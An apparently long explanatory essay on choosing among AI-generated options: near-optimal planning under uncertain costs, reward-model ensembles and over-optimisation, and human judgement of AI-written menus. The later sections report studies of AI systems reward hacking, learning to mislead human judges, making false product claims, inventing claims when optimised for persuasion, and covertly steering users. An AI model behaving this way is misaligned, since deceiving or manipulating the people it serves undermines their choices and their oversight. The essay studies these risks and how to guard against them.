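Someone who could always identify a flawless program would do better than a vote, because 27 of the 48 programs are flawless and about 92% of the groups of three contain at least one. But 18 of the 21 faulty programs failed on only 100 to 1,000 of the million inputs. A user who tried a few dozen inputs would almost certainly see all three programs work, and would have little basis for choosing between them.

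### What is lost without a list

Each ORACLE run rules out some plans for certain, but training a policy provides no such proof. If developers try to train a quiet robot and fail, a quiet policy may still exist.

Sampling supports a weaker limit. If 100 independent answers include none of a certain kind, one can be 95% confident that the model gives that kind less than about 3% of the time. This limit applies to what the model tends to produce, not to which good answers exist. If an excellent solution appears once in 10,000 answers, it takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

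Developers could try to cover the possibilities systematically by dividing each feature of behaviour into ten levels and training one policy for every combination. The number of combinations, or cells, soon becomes unmanageable:

| Features | Cells | Computing time at one hour per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 6 weeks |
| 8 | 10⁸ | 11,000 years |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁶ years |

G-ORACLE could handle eight features because convexity let it fill in the plans between those it had found. Averaging the weights of two neural networks doesn't generally produce a policy halfway between them. A system can still average two policies' visit frequencies by picking one of the policies at random, with equal probability, before each task. But a user who wants a compromise then gets one of the two original policies each time.

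Developers also lack an agreed way to measure how different two policies are. Zahavy and colleagues noted this in 2021, adding that some researchers in their field thought there shouldn't be one. They judged their own results by watching videos. In tests of DOMiNO, Zahavy and colleagues trained some sets of policies to differ in the robot's observed joint movements and others to differ in features that a network had learned. Each kind of set was more varied than the other on the measure it was trained on (1.21 against 1.01 for joint movements, 2.35 against 2.14 for learned features).

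Expected features are also averages, so they can hide rare but important events. Suppose one coding agent never deletes a backup and another does so once in 1,000 tasks. If deletion is a feature, the agents differ on it by only 0.001, so a search for variety would treat them as nearly identical and could easily give more weight to differences in how they name variables.

### Making the search smaller

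One remedy is to ask people which features matter to them and search for variety only in those. Three features with three levels each make 27 combinations, few enough to find a policy for each by training or by targeted requests. The experiment with four answer lengths did this and achieved variety without losing accuracy. People would also know which combinations the search had found no policy for. But each combination would be represented by only one of many possible policies, and all 27 policies could have the same fault in a feature that nobody named.

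Another remedy is to search again after each choice, so the first search doesn't have to cover everything. Li and colleagues tested an automated version for collecting training examples. Their program analysed five earlier attempts at a software problem to find decisions that deserved more effort, such as whether to run the tests after a change. When a new attempt reached one of these decisions, the agent proposed several next steps. The program briefly ran two of them and continued with the one that made more progress.

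Models trained on the resulting examples solved 2.3 percentage points more problems in one benchmark, and 1.6 points more in another, than models trained on independent attempts. Without the earlier attempts as a guide, the same procedure gained only 0.1 points on the first benchmark. Using earlier attempts therefore helped modestly, but no person chose among them. If people did choose, a second search around their favourite would probably repeat any wrong diagnosis shared by the whole first set, so it would be sensible to require at least one new attempt to start from a different explanation of the problem.

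The third option is to offer plans before the system carries any out. A person can compare three short explanations of a crash much faster than three sets of changes to the code, and duplicates are easier to spot. *Multi-Perspective Agentic Program Repair* introduces variety at this stage. One agent examines the structure of the code and another examines what happened when the program ran, before the system writes any fixes. There is also anecdotal support from a user in the forum thread *Cursor 3*, who wrote that plans were often the most valuable part of several attempts at a problem.

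A plan leaves many details open, however. The missile interceptor programs could all have followed the same sound plan for checking whether three points fit inside a circle, and the faulty shortcut would have appeared only in the code. Plans are therefore useful for choosing between approaches. Once a user has chosen one, developers still need several independent implementations of it, and tests aimed at the rare inputs where those implementations disagree.

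## What happens when the costs are only partly known?

Slack compares every solution with the best modelled score, so it only makes sense if the modelled costs are roughly right. They can be wrong because the model contains an uncertain number, such as the price of gas in 2040, or because it omits a term, such as the noise of the town's turbines.

If a number in the cost estimate is uncertain, the near-optimal set may contain the wrong plans, since a plan that costs 4% more than the optimum at one gas price might cost 20% more at another. Leaving a cost out of the estimate doesn't change which plans are within 5% of the optimum on the included costs, but that limit does not cover the omitted cost.

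Uncertain inputs remain a problem even when the slack is very small. *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (2019) found many technologically different European power systems within 0.5% of the lowest cost. But it didn't account for uncertainty in the model's inputs, and errors in cost forecasts are much larger than 0.5%.

### Near-optimal in every scenario

Planners deal with uncertain costs by running the model under several scenarios and keeping only the plans that are near-optimal in all of them. Suppose they compare three plans under two gas prices. A plan's *regret* is how much more it costs than the best plan for the scenario that occurs.

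| Plan | Cost if gas is cheap | Cost if gas is expensive | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 130 | 30% |
| Y | 104 | 105 | 5% |
| Z | 108 | 100 | 8% |

The cheapest plan in each scenario costs 100, so a tolerance of 5% allows plans that cost up to 105. Only Y is within that limit in both scenarios. With a tolerance of 3%, no plan is. Y isn't the cheapest plan in either scenario, so planners who looked only for each scenario's optimum would have found X and Z but missed Y.

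This rule needs no probabilities, so it can be used when nobody knows how likely each gas price is. But it can lead to a different choice from minimising the average cost. If the two prices are equally likely, Z costs 104 on average and Y costs 104.5. Choosing Y would then raise the town's average cost by half a unit but cut its largest possible regret from 8% to 5%. Y has the lowest average cost only if the probability of cheap gas is between about 56% and 86%.

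*Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023) applied the rule to Europe. It mapped the near-optimal set for each of 12 scenarios and kept the designs common to all 12 sets. The scenarios combined three weather years with different costs and limits on land for solar. This method works when there are few decisions, and the study used eight. With more decisions, the sets become too complicated to intersect, and many of the separate searches find plans that fail in some other scenario.

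### A factory site with seven possible futures

Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, avoid the separate searches by putting every scenario into one model. A plan x qualifies if

cost of x in scenario s ≤ (1 + r) × lowest possible cost in scenario s, for every s,

where r is the regret tolerance. Each run then returns a plan that already passes in all the scenarios. The investments have to be the same in every scenario, because a company must build before it knows future prices, but the company can operate its equipment differently once prices are known.

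The case study is an industrial site in Germany that needs steam, heat, cooling and electricity. The model allows investment every five years from 2025 to 2045. The seven scenarios differ in the prices of electricity, natural gas, hydrogen and carbon dioxide certificates, and the certificate price in 2045 ranges from €74 to €700 a tonne.

Schricker and colleagues computed the best plan for each scenario as if the company knew the prices in advance, then tested each plan in all seven scenarios. These plans' largest regrets ranged from 6.1% to 30.9%. A separate plan, chosen to minimise the largest regret, kept it to 2.2%.

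The difference arose because each perfect-foresight plan prepared the site only for the fuel that was cheaper in its own scenario, gas or hydrogen, so none of them could switch. The worst result came from testing the plan for the cheapest-gas scenario in the scenario with the most expensive gas. The 2.2% plan included connections to both the gas and hydrogen grids, and boilers that can burn either fuel.

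### What a little more tolerance buys

A tolerance of 2.2% leaves almost no choice, so Schricker and colleagues explored the set at four higher tolerances and measured how far the capacity of each technology could vary. On average, the ranges at 2.5% were about 30% as wide as at 10%, and at 3.5% they were already about 60% as wide. The ranges therefore widened nearly as much between 2.5% and 3.5% as between 3.5% and 10%. The widening slows because the first substitutions are between technologies that cost almost the same, and later ones are increasingly expensive.

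The ranges also showed which decisions the company can safely make now. At 2.5%, every qualifying plan included contracts for a large share of the available renewable power in 2025 and, from 2030, on-site renewables, heat storage and electric heating and cooling. Making hydrogen on site was never necessary.

However, a wide range doesn't always offer a real choice. Much of the flexibility was *surplus capacity*, which the company would build in addition to other equipment and hardly ever run. Schricker and colleagues point out that it might still be useful as a reserve against outages. Their model leaves out security of supply in all seven scenarios, so it can't be used to distinguish a sensible reserve from waste.

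The search covered 58 decisions because it tracked each technology in each investment year. To make this manageable, Schricker and colleagues measured coverage for every pair of decisions instead of for the whole set. On that measure, the plans they found covered at least 98.5% of the area they had not ruled out. The search could still have missed something important involving three or more decisions at once.

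The set is also valid only for the seven scenarios. Adding an eighth could remove plans but never add any. The method is too cautious in one respect, because it fixes all investments up to 2045 at the start, whereas a real company could change later ones as prices became clearer.

### Policies for a set of possible rewards

AI researchers have studied the same problem with uncertain rewards in place of uncertain prices. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) considered Markov decision processes in which developers know only that the reward belongs to some set R. The limits on R might come from a user's answers to questions. Their method looks for the policy f that achieves

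the minimum over f of the maximum over r in R of [best possible value under r − value of f under r].

The expression in brackets is the regret. An older approach maximises the policy's value under the worst possible reward, which can be needlessly pessimistic. Suppose the town's planners add a third scenario, a recession in which X costs 200, Y 203 and Z 201. Every plan now has its highest cost in the recession, so minimising the highest cost means comparing only the recession costs and choosing X. But X still has a regret of 30% if gas turns out to be expensive, and the regret rule still selects Y.

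To find the policy with the least regret, Regan and Boutilier first list the *nondominated* policies, those that are optimal for at least one reward in the set. A menu could also draw its options from this list, but the list can be very long. In tasks with 64 states, it averaged about 2 policies when the reward had two adjustable parts, 10 with four, 760 with six and 6,116 with eight. The size of the task had much less effect.

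A well-chosen part of the list is enough for the calculation. With 300 to 500 policies, the error in the computed regret fell below 2% in tasks with 128 and 256 states. That is still too many options for a person to handle. A later paper, Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, describes the number of nondominated policies as generally too large to be of much help. Its method adds and removes policies while the user is answering questions.

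In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Regan and Boutilier use regret to choose these questions, and report that this led to optimal policies with very little information about the reward. But the regret limit holds only if the true reward is in the set R. If every reward in R ignores noise, a policy can have almost no regret over R and still wake the sleeping child.

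### Treating the proxy as a clue

Inverse reward design goes a step further by asking what the designer might have forgotten. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the proxy reward as evidence about the true one, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that

probability of choosing this proxy ∝ e^(β × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training),

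where β sets how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

One test used a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target and stay off the grass. The designer trains it on maps with only dirt and grass, then sends it to maps where 5% of the squares are lava. Because the training maps had no lava, a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The method therefore assigns both rewards the same probability.

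Suppose a shortcut through lava saves 2 points, and the possible rewards for entering lava are −10, 0 and 10, all equally likely. Their average is 0, so a robot that maximises the average reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of several plausible rewards, so it goes around the lava.

In the experiments, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the proxy literally. It did so even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. The task was harder when the designer based the proxy on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

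A robot this cautious avoids everything unfamiliar, including things that people would like, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the key to solving this would be asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines cautious planning with batches of such questions. The method also needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. If the sensors recorded only colours, a weighted sum of their readings might be unable to express "avoid lava".

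Of the AI methods discussed here, this one comes closest to dealing with a missing term, but the lava example is a favourable test because lava produced different sensor readings and was absent from training. If the training maps had contained lava and the robot had driven through it, that would have counted as evidence, under the formula, that the designer didn't mind. By the same logic, a planner who had built noisy turbines for years without including noise in the model would appear not to care about noise.

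### Several reward models instead of one

For language models, the usual approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data, with only the random starting point and the order of the data changed. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The penalty is a multiple of the variance, and half the variance worked best in one set of tests. The following scores show how the rules differ:

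| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 9, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean ranks the exploit that fools one model above the good answer, while the other two rules rule it out. All three rules select the exploit that fools every model.

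Coste and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, used a large gold reward model in place of people. In some tests they mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, choosing answers by the lowest score or with the disagreement penalty caused no over-optimisation, even when the system chose from 12,500 answers. Choosing by the mean did cause it when the labels were noisy. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

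Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when the researchers also added a small penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Without an ensemble, they had to make the penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered performance.

### When every model makes the same mistake

The third row of the table turned out to be realistic. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with preferences from real people and more varied ensembles. They trained five language models from scratch, then made five reward models from each. Ensembles of reward models made from different language models worked better than ensembles made from the same one. In a summarisation task, summaries chosen by the more varied ensemble beat the starting model's 90% of the time, compared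 with 87.3% for the less varied ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

However, some exploits worked on every member. An assistant trained to be helpful began to write about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when the goal was factual accuracy.

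Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's members disagree about borderline cases but extend the same pattern, such as a preference for longer summaries, to answers far from their training data. Their agreement on those answers then looks like certainty.

Adding more models to the ensemble doesn't solve this. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble grows, the result of training on its mean approaches that of training on the average of all the models one could have drawn. If that average equals the true reward, the result approaches the best achievable one, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. If the models share an error, training converges on a policy that exploits it.

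Correlated errors also make an ensemble smaller than it looks. If J models have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. In a test by Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, four models were worth about 1.5. Under the formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8.

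Afrin and Shihab also proved that nobody can use the scores alone to detect an error that every model shares. Suppose every model scores confident answers 2 points too high. The scores would be the same if confidence made answers 2 points better, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases. Developers need outside evidence, such as a check of whether an answer is correct.

In a test on mathematics problems, an ensemble of five models picked a correct answer slightly more often than single models did. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem. At least one was correct for about 37% of the problems, but choosing by the ensemble's mean score gave a correct answer for only 10%.

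Methods that rely on disagreement often assume this problem does not occur. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces a reward when a system's value estimates disagree or when human raters do. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small benchmarks. It explicitly assumes that a reward can be badly wrong only where the measured uncertainty is high. A missing term violates that assumption because estimates that all omit it can agree perfectly.

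### Why a missing term needs a wider menu

No scenario, possible reward or ensemble member can contain a harm that nobody thought of. Someone has to notice the harm when looking at the options, and the options have to include a better one.

Protecting against uncertain numbers can take that option away. Suppose plan Y includes a reservoir that would flood a valley, and the residents would consider this as bad as paying 20 more. Counting the flooding, Y costs the town 124 or 125, depending on the gas price. With a tolerance of 5%, Y is the only plan on the menu, so residents who object to the reservoir have no other plan to choose. With a tolerance of 8%, the menu also includes Z, which costs 108 or 100.

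Planners can handle both kinds of ignorance by finding the smallest tolerance that at least one plan can meet, then adding slack to give people more choice. At the German site, the minimum was 2.2%, and raising the tolerance from 2.5% to 3.5% doubled the average range. A company that suspects its model omits something would probably find that extra percentage point worth the risk.

The same reasoning suggests a different use for reward ensembles, though researchers don't appear to have tested it. Instead of training one policy to maximise the lowest score from any reward model in the ensemble, developers could train several policies, reject any whose lowest score falls below a fixed floor, and let people choose among the rest. This would remove policies that exploit errors in only some of the reward models, and people would have a chance to notice policies that exploit errors shared by all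 of them.

### Costs that nobody sees in time

People can reject a harm only if they see it before they choose. Residents can imagine a flooded valley from a map, but other costs are harder to notice.

Some costs take time to appear. A content recommender's effect on advertising revenue is visible within days, but its effect on well-being may not be visible for months. Users who compare two versions for a week could therefore prefer the one that will eventually make them unhappier.

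Other costs fall on people who aren't choosing. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, the self-driving cars kept the motorway moving by blocking its on-ramps. Drivers on the motorway might well have picked that policy from the options offered, and only the drivers stuck on the ramps would have known what was wrong with it. The people choosing therefore need to include, or at least hear from, members of every group an option could affect.

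Irreversible costs make mistakes of both kinds more serious, and trials are most valuable for choices that people can't undo. Suppose an option saves 5 but has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 40. If nobody can undo the harm, adopting the option at once is worth 1 on average. Before subtracting the cost of the trial, a trial that always revealed the harm in time would raise this to 4.5, and one that caught it half the time would raise it to 2.75. If people could instead cancel the option after suffering a harm of only 4, and lose the saving, adopting it at once would be worth 4.1, so a trial could add at most 0.4.

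### What a small trial can reveal

Suppose the town builds one unit of wind as a trial. The residents find that it saves 0.5 compared with solar and does 0.2 of noise harm, so wind looks like a good choice. If they assume that ten units would have ten times the effect, they will expect a net gain of 3. They would actually lose 15, because the harm grows with the square of the amount of wind.

A second step corrects the mistake. Two units of wind cause 0.8 of harm, four times as much as one unit. The second unit saved 0.5 but added 0.6 of harm, so the town should stop there. Its true cost is then 104.8, compared with the best possible 104.7. Trials at two or more sizes can reveal harm that grows faster than the size of the option, which a single small trial would miss.

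AI systems could have the same problem. One copy of a trading system might be harmless even if ten thousand copies would destabilise a market. Developers could release a policy to 100 users, then 1,000, then 10,000, and check at each stage whether complaints grow faster than the number of users. They would also have to make each stage long enough for the slowest harm they are worried about to appear.

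Rare harms take long trials to detect. If a coding agent deletes a backup once in 1,000 tasks, testers need to run about 3,000 tasks to be fairly sure of catching it, and they also have to check the backups. A trial that records only the proxy reward leaves out whatever the training reward left out, so testers should measure outcomes that weren't used in training and ask the people affected an open question about what changed.

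The methods for handling uncertain numbers can also help developers decide what to test. Inverse reward design identifies situations that the designer never considered, such as the first square of lava a robot meets. Developers could send a cheap robot to find out whether the unfamiliar thing is lava or a pot of gold, instead of always avoiding it.

Planners can also put off the decisions that would commit them most and learn from the results of the others first. Schricker and colleagues measured how much of their range the other decisions keep after the company fixes one. With a tolerance of 2.5%, a typical decision left the others 73% of their range. Decisions to build surplus capacity left 58%, and the rest left 87%. But this measure covers only the decisions and costs in the model, so a plan that floods a valley could still appear to keep every option open.

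## Can the human choice be trusted when an AI writes the options?

Trials let people judge what an option does. More often they have to choose from descriptions, which the AI system that produced the options may also have written. Their judgement is then a proxy for the true objective, and picking the option that looks best is another round of optimising a proxy.

### Choosing as another round of optimisation

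Suppose that the true quality of the options varies around 0 with a standard deviation of σu, and that a person judges each option with an independent error of standard deviation σe. If both follow normal distributions and the person picks the best-looking of k options, the expected true quality of the pick is

σu² / √(σu² + σe²) × m(k),

where m(k) is the average of the highest of k standard normal draws. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* uses an equivalent formula. With both deviations at 1, a menu of two is worth 0.40, a menu of five 0.82 and a menu of ten 1.09.

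When scores are noisy, the option that scores highest tends to be overrated. The best-looking of ten options appears to be worth 2.18 but is really worth 1.09, which is still more than the real worth of the best-looking option from a smaller menu.

Exploits change this. Suppose that each option has a 2% chance of being an exploit worth −5 that always looks best. The chance of finding at least one on the menu is 1 − 0.98^k, which is 4% for two options and 18% for ten. The last column of the table assumes that the person recognises half of the exploits and sets them aside:

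| Options | No exploits | Exploits never spotted | Half the exploits spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.09 | −0.03 | 0.50 |

If nobody spots the exploits, the best menu has four options. A fifth would add 0.09 to the value of a menu without exploits, but the extra risk of an exploit would lower the value by slightly more. If people spot half the exploits, the best menu has seven options, and a menu of ten becomes worth having.

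The calculation assumes that exploits occur independently, but a language model's answers to the same request are often alike. If one flaw affected either all ten options or none, the menu would contain exploits only 2% of the time and would be worth 0.97. In that 2% of cases, the person would have no better option to switch to.

It also assumes that every option is equally hard to judge. Suppose a person can judge one option exactly and another only with an error of standard deviation 3. Picking whichever looks better gives an expected quality of 0.24, while properly discounting the option that is harder to judge gives 0.42. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, proved that always taking the highest estimate can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule, even after subtracting a fixed multiple of each option's error. An AI system that makes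 some of its options harder to judge therefore makes them more likely to be chosen by mistake.

### Training on approval

The 2% in this example is invented, and training can raise the real figure. The standard evidence is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). Some models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and another model wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program.

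After training, people approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more likely to be correct. Before training, they accepted 41–47% of the wrong answers and 30% of the wrong programs. Afterwards, they accepted 65–70% of the wrong answers and 48% of the wrong programs. The model was rewarded for writing programs that passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a judge's tests, and they were harder to read, so judges relied on those tests even more.

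Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later weakened this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which reports major faults in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was never given the passages. The models therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though they could still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human judging. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

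The dispute suggests that the danger depends on what the judge can see. Shoppers, for example, often can't check a product before buying it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulated this with an assistant that knew the features of three products and a customer, played by another language model, who saw at most the price. The customer could buy one product or none. Buying nothing was worth 0, a product without the feature they needed was worth −1, and a suitable one was worth up to 1. When they trained the assistant on satisfaction ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose while the true value fell below 0, so the customers would have done better to buy nothing.

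In *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group examined what such an assistant told shoppers. When it had no information about a feature, it claimed 85% of the time that the product had it, up from 21% before training. When its information showed that the feature was missing or unsuitable, it still made the claim 68% of the time, up from 12%. The model's internal probability estimates changed much less than its claims, so confusion about the facts doesn't explain the increase. The models were small and trained on a narrow task, so the percentages may not apply to current products.

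### Persuasive descriptions

People may also choose badly from a menu of honest options if the descriptions favour one of them. Current AI systems are very good at writing such descriptions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations, in experiments with 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

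AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. AI wrote 294 words per message and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

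When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline comes too late if someone has already approved a reservoir or deleted a database based on a choice made on the first day. A waiting period might help with such decisions, but this study doesn't show how long it would have to be.

Making a model more persuasive tends to make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, with another model as the juror. The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief. With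 a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also invented more claims when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't trained on.

People may not notice when they get an option they didn't pick. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. People missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised qualities that only the rejected answer had. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, which made the swaps harder to spot. Even so, the result suggests developers should automatically check that a system carries out the selected option. It also makes people's stated reasons weaker evidence of what they want, which is a problem if those reasons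 guide the next search.

### A generator with aims of its own

An AI system might also pursue an aim that depends on what people choose, or on whether they choose anything. The economics paper *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models a human adviser in this position, who agrees with the decision-maker about which of two projects is better but gains nothing if the decision-maker rejects both. The first project is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and the second is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6. Only the adviser knows the values.

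Suppose that rejecting both projects is worth 5.25 to the decision-maker. If the adviser always recommended the better project, the first would be worth 7 when recommended, but the second would be worth only 5 on average, so the decision-maker would reject it. The adviser therefore sometimes recommends the worse project. When the projects are worth 1 and 4, the adviser recommends the first 40% of the time. This raises the second project's average value when recommended to 5.25, which makes the recommendation more credible, and the decision-maker accepts it a quarter of the time.

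The decision-maker gets 5.7 on average. If the fallback of rejecting both options had been worth only 5, the adviser would have given honest advice and the average would have been 6. A better fallback can therefore leave the decision-maker worse off, because it gives the adviser more reason to recommend whatever the decision-maker will accept. If the fallback is worth more than 5.5, the decision-maker ignores the advice.

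A coding agent has a similar incentive if it earns reward whenever a user accepts one of its solutions. It might learn to offer fixes that users readily approve, even when it has found a better but less familiar one. This is an inference from the economic model, which assumes that both sides reason perfectly about each other.

Advisers can also make an option look better by manipulating the alternatives. Che and colleagues show that when an adviser recommends one of two projects, improving the other makes the recommended one more acceptable, because it was chosen over a stronger alternative. Someone who doesn't ask how strong the alternatives were will be too impressed by an option chosen over four weak ones.

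Adding a weak alternative can even reverse a preference. In the *decoy effect*, which Huber and colleagues demonstrated in 1982, people shift towards one of two options when a third is added that is clearly worse than that option but not worse than the other. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the experiment, in which some people chose between two products and others chose from the same two plus a decoy.

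Suppose the town's residents are choosing between all wind, which costs 100 and is noisy, and all solar, which costs 105 and is quiet. The generator adds a plan with older turbines that costs 102 and is slightly noisier than all wind, so nobody should want it. But adding it moves all wind from noisiest to the middle on noise, while all wind is still the cheapest and solar the most expensive. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that this change in rankings can be enough to reverse the choice if people compare options one attribute at a time. Someone who chooses accurately would lose nothing, because the decoy doesn't change which plan is best for them.

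A system can also steer people while appearing neutral. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested an AI assistant with a hidden incentive to move people towards one of four options. The assistant was told to discuss all four in a balanced way and nudge people subtly.

If a generator actively works against people, the 2% risk no longer applies, because it can make every option on the menu an exploit. A longer menu then mainly gives the generator more chances to deceive people. If they spot half of the exploits, a single exploit gets past them 50% of the time, but at least one of five gets past them 97% of the time.

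### When suspicion rejects good options

People could respond by distrusting everything the system proposes, but that has a drawback too. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) describes a proposer who knows eight possible policies and proposes one. Each policy gives the proposer x and the responder 2 − x, where x is random and averages 1. Most policies benefit both sides, but the proposer prefers a high x. The responder has a 25% chance of being able to evaluate the proposal.

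When both sides reason correctly, the proposer in about 84% of cases offers a policy that benefits both. But a responder who can't evaluate the proposal accepts it only 17% of the time, because the proposer might have picked it for selfish reasons. On average, the responder gains 0.10 and the proposer 0.58. If the proposer instead drew one of the eight policies at random, the responder would gain 1.03 and the proposer 0.90.

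A broad menu also reduces the problem. If the proposer had to show all eight policies, a responder who couldn't tell them apart could pick one at random and gain 1 on average. One who could evaluate them would gain almost 1.9. Overall, the responder would average 1.22 and the proposer 0.78, so both would do better than with a single proposal.

Ali and colleagues find that a narrow menu can leave the responder worse off. For example, if the proposer shows only the two policies that are best for the proposer (those with the highest x), a responder who picks one at random loses 0.22 on average. If the proposer shows the best four instead, a random pick gains the responder 0.37 on average.

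A long menu helps here because it leaves the proposer less freedom to choose which options from a fixed list people see, but menus should be small in the exploit calculation because each extra option is a new chance of a serious error. Developers can address both problems by generating many candidates and having a separate program draw a few at random from those that meet a fixed standard. The menu is then short, and the generator doesn't decide which candidates reach it. This method still fails if the generator produces only bad candidates.

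### Who describes the options

Using several generators stops any one of them from supplying every option, but they shouldn't describe their own options, because competition between them would then reward exaggeration. Suppose that ten options are equally good, nine descriptions overstate or understate their quality at random, and the tenth is accurate. Someone who picks the option that sounds best will choose the accurately described one only if the other nine descriptions are all understatements. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) makes this calculation for bidders at an auction and gets about one chance in 500.

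A separate critic could describe every option in the same short form, saying what it does better and worse than the others. Equal length matters because people evaluating language-model answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations (*Plausibility as Failure*, 2025). In the persuasion experiments, limiting the AI's length and speed removed its advantage over trained humans, but it was still as persuasive as the best debaters, so brevity alone won't make a description fair. Apparently nobody has tested whether short descriptions of the differences help people choose between AI solutions.

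AI critics also have weaknesses. Wu also tested language models as judges and found that they often gave up a stated preference under mild social pressure, at a median rate of 91% across 13 models. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that adding an inferior candidate could sway older GPT models' hiring choices. A critic should therefore not see the generator's arguments for its favourite, and comparing options two at a time would remove a decoy's influence.

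Wei and colleagues found that training their models to detect fabrications did not, on its own, reliably make them persuade more honestly. Guidance on acceptable methods, combined with penalties for misleading ones, worked better. This is a reason to penalise the generator for false descriptions during training, as well as using a critic to catch them afterwards.

### Rejecting everything, and checking independently

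People need an option to reject the whole menu, because otherwise they have to choose an exploit of the reward's flaws when the menu contains nothing else. The main limitation of this option, shown in the shopping simulation, is that customers who believed false claims saw no reason to use it. In the two-project example, the option to reject also led the adviser to skew the recommendations.

The decision-maker in that example can do better by committing to a rule in advance. If they promise to accept the first project whenever the adviser recommends it and the second a quarter of the time, the adviser has no reason to distort the advice. The decision-maker then averages about 6.1 instead of 5.7. People choosing software are unlikely to accept recommendations by lottery, but they could write down what a solution has to achieve before they see the options. That would at least stop a persuasive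 description from changing the standard.

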